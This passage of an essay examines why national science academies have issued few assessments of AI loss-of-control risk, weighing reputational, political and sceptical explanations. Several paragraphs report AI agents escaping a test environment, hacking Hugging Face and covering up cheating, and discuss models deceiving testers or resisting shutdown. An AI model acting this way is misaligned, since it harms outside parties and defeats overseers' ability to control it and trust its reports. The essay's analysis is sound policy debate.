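The main study of how an academy protects its credibility is *Science on Stage* (2000), by Stephen Hilgartner, who studied science and society at Cornell University. It compares three National Academy of Sciences reports on diet and health. One was very influential, critics largely discredited another, and the Academy cancelled the third before publication. According to Stanford University Press's page on the book, one of the three was a proposed revision of the Recommended Daily Allowances, the official guide to how much of each nutrient people need.

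Hilgartner (2000), in *Enter advisers, stage left, with facts*, summarised the argument by comparing scientific advice to theatre. The audience sees a report that presents the committee as unanimous. The disagreements and abandoned drafts stay backstage, where confidentiality rules keep outsiders from using them to tell a different story. The Academy also publishes descriptions of its procedures that present the backstage work as impartial and free of vested interests.

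Critics try to discredit an academy's report by pointing to uncertainty, finding experts who disagree or claiming that its authors are biased. Insiders sometimes help them by leaking documents. A report on loss of control would be open to all of these attacks. A critic could quote the wide range of expert estimates, cite Yann LeCun's disagreement with Geoffrey Hinton, and list every committee member who had taken money from an AI company or a foundation worried about extinction.

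An academy also risks more than a scientist who signs an open letter. The National Research Council alone produced more than 200 assessment reports a year, according to *Experts Assessing Experts* (2019) from CAI, a Massachusetts public radio station. If one report made the institution look foolish, readers might trust the others less.

Hilgartner did not study which subjects the Academy avoids, so the book cannot show that fear of embarrassment stops it from addressing a danger. The Academy returned to diet, a contentious subject, after at least one of the two failures. Hilgartner also thought that confidentiality had some merits, and warned that opening meetings to the public might only move sensitive discussions further from public view.

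An academy may also see protecting its credibility as a duty. The National Academy of Sciences' *The Science of Science Communication II* (2014), a colloquium summary, includes the principle that when experts certify that they know something, the public should be confident that they do. A leader who believes this might refuse, for the public's sake, to warn about loss of control, and to outsiders the decision would look just like self-protection.

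People do sometimes blame experts for missing a danger. Hilgartner mentions the BSE affair, which damaged trust in scientific advice. British officials assured the public that beef was safe before scientists linked "mad cow disease" to a fatal illness in humans. But those officials had given a false reassurance, and an academy that had said nothing about beef would have had much less to apologise for. This fits the academies' record on loss of control quite well, since they have given neither a detailed warning nor a reassurance.

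### Would a warning look like advertising?

Some people suspect AI companies of talking about extinction to make their products seem powerful. An academy that repeated the warning might look as if it had fallen for a sales pitch. Mathematicians had a similar worry three months before the Fellows wrote to Paul Nurse, when the Leiden Declaration asked their discipline not to help promote AI companies, according to the Malaysian newspaper The Star.

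An academy might also not want to be associated with some of the people who warn about these risks. In 2025 Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed a call to prohibit "superintelligence", meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at almost all mental tasks. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* reported that Prince Harry, the political strategist Steve Bannon and the musician will.i.am also signed, and raised the question of whether fears about superintelligence feed the hype around AI.

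The signatories wanted the ban to last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build superintelligence safely. Establishing whether scientists agree is part of an academy's job, and an academy could do it without supporting a ban.

The simplest form of the publicity theory has become harder to believe. The Korea Times' *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026) reports that by October 2026 Anthropic had acknowledged in a regulatory filing that its products may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A regulatory filing is an unlikely place to seek publicity. But the filing is also weak evidence of danger, because companies often list remote risks to protect themselves from lawsuits.

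That editorial is a good example of the criticism a warning would attract. It argued that extinction scenarios are "far from an expert consensus" and that flaws in oversight and engineering were more to blame for the recent incidents with rogue AI systems than mysterious new abilities. But it also called for Congress to fund testing of high-risk models, so its criticism probably would not have extended to a careful academy study.

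An academy is better placed than a company to examine the danger, because it does not sell AI. It could even conclude that the companies exaggerate. The Fellows tried to address the suspicion by stating that they had no significant involvement with AI companies, and academies already screen their committees for financial interests. Fear of seeming to advertise AI could explain why an academy would not endorse a warning, but it does not justify failing to investigate the warning.

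### Politics in Washington and London

A warning might also anger the government. The European Commission's president mildly rebuked Anne Glover, then the Commission's chief scientific adviser, after her claim that genetically modified foods were no riskier than conventional ones caused controversy. Her claim was reassuring, so advisers can get into political trouble for reassuring people as well as for alarming them.

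In the United States, a warning would probably have been unwelcome. Castanet reported in 2025 that President Trump's staff had tried to reduce limits on AI development. In September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive called for companies to slow down, Trump and several members of his government expressed a contrasting view, according to The Standard's *King Charles warns tech bosses of 'existential dangers' of AI*.

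The academies were already in a weak position. Marcia McNutt, then president of the National Academy of Sciences, described the past year for science as "filled with turmoil" (Mogensen, 2026, *U.S. science must innovate or die, National Academy of Sciences president says*). The next month, Trump ordered officials to consider cutting off the academies' federal money.

The Royal Society was under almost the opposite pressure. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI might outpace people's ability to control it. He was quoting the government's AI Security Institute, which believed this could happen "on the current course" but was "highly uncertain", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham wanted the G20 to agree on a response in 2027.

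Burnham spoke only days before early December, so the Royal Society had little time to respond to the speech. But British ministers had been discussing the dangers of frontier AI since they hosted the Bletchley summit in 2023. Political exposure may explain some of NASEM's caution since Trump returned to office, but not why the Royal Society has also avoided assessing loss of control, when the British government would probably have welcomed the help.

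### The Royal Society and Elon Musk

The best evidence of how the Royal Society's leaders think about its standing comes from the dispute over Musk, who became a Fellow in 2018. In early 2025 many scientists wanted the Society to act against him over his public statements and his role in cutting US research funding. *An open letter to the President of the Royal Society* criticised the Society for failing to recognise that he had broken its code of conduct. The letter was open to any scientist, and 3,494 people signed it.

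More than 150 Fellows of the Royal Society met on 3 March. Afterwards the Society announced that they had agreed on the need to "stand up for science", but it did not specifically mention the motion to expel Elon Musk, according to Times Higher Education's *Elon Musk survives Royal Society expulsion bid*.

Later that month Adrian Smith, then the Society's president, sent Fellows a confidential letter, which leaked. He told them the Council thought that judging whether Fellows' opinions and actions were acceptable "could do more harm than good", both to the Society and to science. Some Fellows at the meeting had feared that removing Musk would bring accusations of politicising science, according to Times Higher Education's *Royal Society condemned over inaction on Elon Musk fellowship* (2025).

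So the Society's leaders did consider harm to the institution when they decided what to do, as the reputational explanation requires. The Society also gave this reason publicly, in the same words, in a statement that ThePrint quoted.

The Musk case only partly resembles the case of AI risk. No Fellow had been expelled in more than 150 years, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk faces exile from 365 year old Royal Society scientific institution* (2025), so taking no action against Musk was normal. The Council was also reluctant to judge people's views, especially political ones. But whether an AI system might resist being shut down is a scientific question, which the Society could assess without judging any Fellow.

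Calling AI an emergency would be closer to taking sides. If the Society did so, 42 of its members would have persuaded it to adopt a view that some others reject. A Council that did not want to choose between Fellows over Musk might not want to do so over AI. But Nurse had replaced Smith as president by the time the mathematicians wrote, and might weigh the risks differently.

The Society was also willing to criticise Musk in public, despite its Council's concern for its standing. Smith (2025), in *A statement from the President of the Royal Society*, repeated on 1 October that the Society should not police Fellows' political opinions, but criticised Musk's contribution to a rally as an example of "the language of violence".

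Inaction did not protect the Society from blame. Dorothy Bishop, an Oxford neuroscientist who had resigned her fellowship in protest, condemned its stance, and Dennis Hansen, a biologist at the University of Zurich, called the decision "utterly pathetic and cowardly". They could criticise it because they knew the Society had made a choice, whereas few people notice when an academy decides not to commission a report.

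### Controversies that academies accepted

Academies do not simply avoid controversy. In 2025, NASEM paid for its own climate review while the government was trying to withdraw the finding under review. The same year, the Royal Society published the Fellows' *Letter to the Prime Minister with concerns at the outcome* (2025), which criticised a review of the school curriculum and said that a "broken education system" was holding young people and the country back.

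These cases show that academies will risk making enemies, but the academies involved were unlikely to be proved wrong. The climate committee, for example, could rely on decades of measurements. If an academy warns about loss of control, the greater risk to its reputation is that the danger turns out to be small.

The 1974 warning about engineered bacteria is a better test of that risk, because the dangers later looked smaller than Paul Berg's group had feared. The Defense Department still asked the National Academy of Sciences to assess nuclear winter less than a decade later. That assessment was uncertain, and governments kept asking the academies for advice after it too.

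The two cases suggest that an academy can survive an overstated warning if it is honest about how little it knows, but they are too few to show that false alarms do little harm to an academy's reputation. The habit of "least drama" that researchers found in climate science gives the reputational explanation some support, but it could also come from ordinary scientific caution.

### When silence becomes the embarrassment

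The reputational risks for academies may have changed during 2026. When the UN's scientific panel on AI released its first findings in July, Secretary-General António Guterres said, "We can no longer say we did not know," according to dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*. On 17 September King Charles warned technology executives about the "existential dangers" of AI in the wrong hands, and said people wanted reassurance that "we will not lose control of our destiny". British monarchs avoid political controversy, so a cautious institution could evidently now mention the subject without seeming too eccentric.

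The Fellows also made it much harder for the Royal Society's response, or lack of one, to go unnoticed. They published their letter on the day they sent it, with a covering note, *Mathematicians concerned about the pace of development of AI* (2026). If an AI system caused a disaster in 2028, an inquiry could ask Nurse and the Council what they had done after 42 Fellows and Foreign Members warned them in writing.

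If an academy raised a false alarm now, a prime minister and a UN panel would have made the same mistake, which should make it less embarrassing. Suppose the reputational damage from a false alarm has fallen from 10 units to 5, and the damage from a missed danger has risen from 1 unit to 20. The probability of danger needed to justify a warning would fall from about 91% to 20%.

NASEM may have noticed the change. Kearney began the September article on NASEM's AI safety work by saying that worries about the newest models had been "dominating headlines". It looks as though NASEM did not want to seem absent from the discussion, although the article could equally be routine publicity.

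If the academies have been silent mainly to protect their reputation, they should speak soon. The Royal Society had not publicly replied by early December, about 11 weeks after the letter, but that is a short time for an academy. A statement in 2027 would not prove that reputation was the motive, because the evidence about AI has changed along with the politics. If the Society still says nothing about loss of control a year after a British prime minister warned of it, fear of looking alarmist will be a much less convincing explanation.

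## Could saying little be the right judgement?

The academies may have had good reasons to say little. Their leaders could have considered the warnings about extinction and loss of control, found them unconvincing or better left to others, and spent their committees' time on other subjects. Sceptics have argued that the danger is far-fetched, that talking about it draws attention away from harms AI already causes, and that other organisations are better placed to assess it.

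The sceptics could be right about AI even if the academies were wrong to say so little about it. An academy that doubts the risk can still examine it, conclude that AI is very unlikely to escape human control, and explain why, as the British academies did about grey goo in 2004. A report like that would have filled the gap as well as a warning would have.

### Is the danger credible enough to study?

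Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, thinks fears of an unstoppable AI takeover are overblown, according to TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington State. He considers the biggest danger to be "capture and centralized control of AI", because AI will shape most of the information people receive. If he is right, a false alarm could do serious damage. A government frightened of rogue AI might, for example, license only three companies to build advanced models, giving those companies the kind of control he fears.

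Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more detailed sceptical case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They discuss a famous thought experiment in which a very powerful AI system, told to make as many paperclips as possible, seizes the world's resources to do so. They reply that nobody would give such power to a system that takes orders so literally. If a robot was told to fetch paperclips quickly and it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down and its makers would redesign it. In their view, a system would have to pass many small tests like this before anyone trusted it with important decisions.

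A more capable system might behave well in tests and misbehave after gaining power. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but consider this an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internal workings and use other AI systems to detect deception. Governments and companies can also protect vital infrastructure separately, so a model that fooled its testers would still face other defences.

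An incident in July 2026 partly tested this argument. OpenAI models broke out of their test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* described it as the first publicly known attack that autonomous AI agents had designed and carried out successfully. The bad behaviour appeared during testing, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But the test itself harmed an outside company, so developers cannot assume that testing for such behaviour is safe.

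Some sceptics accept the facts of the attack but doubt the alarming interpretation. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, published in Breakthrough Journal, acknowledges that the agents violated instructions, broke into outside databases and covered up cheating, but sees little evidence that they acted of their own volition. That may be true, but an AI system does not need wishes of its own to evade its operators. Stuart Russell argues that a goal people gave it is enough.

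Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they discuss, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could help to find out whether it is. They think it resembles the risk from the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was always going to hit or miss, so the 2% reflected what the astronomers did not yet know, and further measurements settled the matter. A 10% estimate of the chance of nuclear war is different, because the outcome depends on events that nobody can observe in advance.

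On that definition, being speculative is a reason to study a danger. The astronomers kept measuring YR4 even though the threat might turn out to be nothing. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from forecasters who expect much faster progress, argues that a risk should not get low priority just because it is speculative.

Narayanan and Kapoor think a consensus among experts is unlikely because the two sides have such different worldviews. An academy could still settle some of the facts, such as how often current models deceive their testers and how often the testers notice, even if its committee disagreed about what a model in 2035 would do.

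They also explain why governments can't simply compromise. Keeping powerful models in a few hands might help contain a superintelligence, but it would concentrate power. Releasing models openly would spread power and help more people build defences, but it could let a dangerous system loose. If the two policies conflict this badly, a government needs to know which danger is more likely and would benefit from an academy's help working that out.

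Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) restated their position in May of that year in *AI as Normal Technology*, a newsletter named after the essay. They agreed that AI creates risks of misuse but opposed "extraordinary" government intervention. They consider an intervention more extraordinary if it restricts activity before any harm has occurred, burdens companies instead of the people who misuse their products, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They pointed out that controls on nuclear weapons work partly because enriched uranium is hard to obtain, and that AI has no similar bottleneck. They preferred to strengthen society's defences.

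That essay came out two months before the attack on Hugging Face, and it is mainly about misuse. It is a good argument against an academy recommending emergency powers on thin evidence, but not against an academy assessing loss of control. Such an assessment would give legislators information for the normal process that Kapoor and Narayanan want to protect.

Sceptics often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a professional body for AI researchers. Brookings reported that 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. The association's president, Francesca Rossi, led a panel of 24 researchers who examined 17 topics between summer 2024 and spring 2025, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. The panel's survey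 of the association's members drew 475 responses. Academics gave 67% of them and corporate researchers 19%, and about a fifth of respondents were students (AAAI, 2025).

This is evidence about one route to very capable AI, which is building bigger versions of today's models. Someone could doubt that this route will produce AI that matches people at most intellectual work, and still expect a new method to succeed in ten years. TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone* lists Russell, who has warned about extinction, as a contributor to the panel's report. Respondents also cared about risk. According to the summary in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, 77% put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing general intelligence directly.

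The survey is also old for this field. Its respondents answered well over a year before AI systems produced the proofs that alarmed the Royal Society's mathematicians. Brookings used the figure to support its advice to put other problems first, but even it added that the industry would eventually have to face existential risk if it wanted to build generally intelligent systems.

*Big bang, low bar* (2024), by the philosopher Huw Price, is the most direct reply to the claim that the danger is not credible enough. It relies on the same principle as the earlier formula for warnings, that a worse disaster deserves attention at a lower probability. The article appeared in a Royal Society journal, although publication does not commit the Society to its argument.

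Price suggested the risk of a serious accident on a commercial flight as a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to the whole species. There are about 100,000 commercial flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, so the risk is roughly 1 in 10 million per flight. A sceptic who is 99% sure that AI will not cause extinction still allows a 1 in 100 chance that it will, which is 100,000 times Price's limit.

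Like the formula, this rule could seem to justify alarm about anything. Price replied that the estimates for AI are far from tiny and that some of the field's leading scientists take them seriously. LeCun could answer that these estimates are guesses and that other leading scientists disagree, as Price accepted. But Price, without claiming that the sceptics are wrong, argued that they need a very strong case before telling everyone else to set the danger aside, and no academy has published one.

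### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

One of the clearest objections of this kind came from inside an academy. In October 2024 the Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences, published its *Discussion Paper on the responsible development and use of generative AI*, by a philosopher, a lawyer and a computer scientist. The paper identifies the computer scientist, Ulrike von Luxburg, as a member of the academy.

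In *Generative AI*, Simon, Spiecker gen. Döhmann and von Luxburg (2024) warned readers not to be distracted by "pseudo debates", among which they listed "the end of humanity due to AI", the disappearance of the labour market and the idea that chatbots are conscious. They wanted people to concentrate on "real and urgent risks" and described seven problem areas, including bias, deception, the power of those who control AI, and confusion over who is responsible for its decisions.

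These problems are serious. A bank's AI system might reject a man's loan application for a discriminatory reason, while a second system tells him that his income is too low. Simon and her colleagues explain that even a thorough outside technical check might not reveal the real reason. The man needs help now, and we can see that he has been wronged without speculating about future technology.

Their reason for dismissing extinction is much weaker. They argue that current AI systems recognise and recombine patterns without understanding or consciousness. But people could lose control of a system that understands nothing, provided it acted effectively and they couldn't stop it. Simon and colleagues themselves include "non-controllability" among the risks that are partly inherent in generative AI. They write that the loss of control is worst when a person has no way to change an AI system's decision,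 for instance because the system is built into other software. They also warn that a language model's explanations of its own output are unreliable. These points could start an argument for worrying about more capable systems, but the paper does not develop it.

The paper has limited standing, because its front matter says its ideas are not the position of the Leopoldina, Germany's national academy. Earlier that year, the Leopoldina had signed the G7 academies' statement about risks to human control. On the scale used for the British, American and G7 documents, the paper makes a passing mention of extinction, and does so only to set the subject aside. It gives the subject a few sentences, too few to assess the danger, even sceptically.

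Other critics see distraction as a deliberate strategy. In *The AI distraction machine*, Mulgan (2026) argued that to raise money, technology leaders need to emphasise AI's transformative power, but they then have to explain why private companies should be in charge of it. One of their solutions, according to Mulgan, is to support ethics centres and model safety research as an alternative to legislation. Mulgan considered the 2023 Bletchley summit a prime example.

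Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* similarly complained that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate. When employees of AI companies predicted extinction in September 2026, few journalists asked where the predictions came from. The article also observed that politics and culture have few resources for criticising scientists' and technologists' claims. A national academy is one of those resources, but it would have to examine the predictions to expose any exaggeration.

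The distraction argument also includes a testable factual claim. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, run between February and June 2024. In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate harms, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated outcomes on measures such as how likely AI was to cause them.

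The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm also rose by 0.18 points in the first study, and showed no clear change in the third. Participants in all groups considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

In one contrary result, from the second study, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The result narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and the larger third study did not reproduce it. Hoes does not seem to have wanted to defend warnings about extinction, since she contrasted present threats with "sci-fi doom" when announcing the findings, in a post that *Worries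 about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes.

The experiments measured what people thought shortly after reading five headlines. They did not measure how ministers divide their time or how academies divide their budgets. Academies may face a trade-off even if the public can worry about several risks at once. If NASEM can afford only four AI studies in a year, a study of loss of control might replace one on biased medical software.

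That would justify giving loss of control a low priority, but not leaving it out altogether. If present harms deserved nine-tenths of an academy's attention to AI, one in ten of its AI reports would still be about extinction or loss of control.

A public body can worry that catastrophic AI risk distracts from other problems and still examine that risk. Britain's House of Lords concluded that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the Lords also judged that catastrophic risks could not be ruled out, citing the possible uncontrolled spread of dangerous capabilities and a lack of early-warning signs. The article still argues against treating extinction as the most important risk, on the grounds that this focus in rich countries neglects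 people in poorer ones whom AI already threatens. Many sceptics should be able to accept the Lords' conclusion, and an academy could have reached a similar one.

### Are other organisations better placed?

The best reason for an academy to avoid a full study is probably that government institutes can test new models far faster than a volunteer committee can review them. Britain already has such an institute, and Germany's National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to set one up, according to LawAI (2026), a legal research organisation. Think tanks are also working on the subject. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) introduced a report on loss of control that includes a framework for reducing the risk.

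An academy might add little, because most of its evidence would come from the institutes' publications, which Yoshua Bengio's team and the UN panel would probably have reviewed already.

However, the specialists' access is less secure than it looks. Anthropic refused to give the UK's AI Security Institute its Mythos 5.1 model for testing before release, according to TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'*. In the United States, TVW reports, developers voluntarily let intelligence agencies examine frontier models before release. The developers can stop doing so, and the agencies may have good reasons not to publish what they find.

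An academy would have even less access to AI models than an institute, but it would also have less to lose by criticising the companies that make them. An institute that depends on a company's cooperation may hesitate to criticise that company shortly before it needs the next model. A committee of professors working from published evidence does not have this problem, although some members may hope for research funding from the same company.

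Independent experts can also question what companies choose to publish. In May 2026 Google claimed that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues pointed out that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google had released neither the code nor the records of the agents' work. They wanted academics, nonprofits and governments to do more independent evaluation. A committee could ask similar questions about a company's claim that its newest model does not resist being shut down.

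Academies depend on public money too, but they are more independent of government than a government institute is. Ministers decide what an institute works on, and Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In the 1980s the US government's nuclear weapons laboratories had far better access to data than any academy, but the Defense Department still asked the National Academy of Sciences about nuclear winter.

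Academies may also have more standing with the public. Price listed national academies among the authoritative voices that can "stand back from the noise" and improve a debate about a new risk. This is plausible, but no survey appears to show that people would trust an academy more than a government institute or a group of university researchers on this subject. People who already distrust experts may not care which institution an expert belongs to.

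If other organisations do most of the technical work, an academy could still spend three months reviewing the existing assessments and explain which claims about loss of control are well supported, which are disputed and which are guesses. Or it could just publish a two-page statement saying that it considers the International AI Safety Report the best available account and will not duplicate it. A minister would then know that the academy had considered the danger and chosen to leave it to others.

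The G7 academies came fairly close to this in 2025 when they cited that report. None of the academies' AI documents surveyed earlier appears to give other organisations' work as a reason for leaving out loss of control. The NASEM committee on safety-critical machine learning gave a different reason, that the concerns were poorly defined, but an independent scientific committee could have helped to define them.
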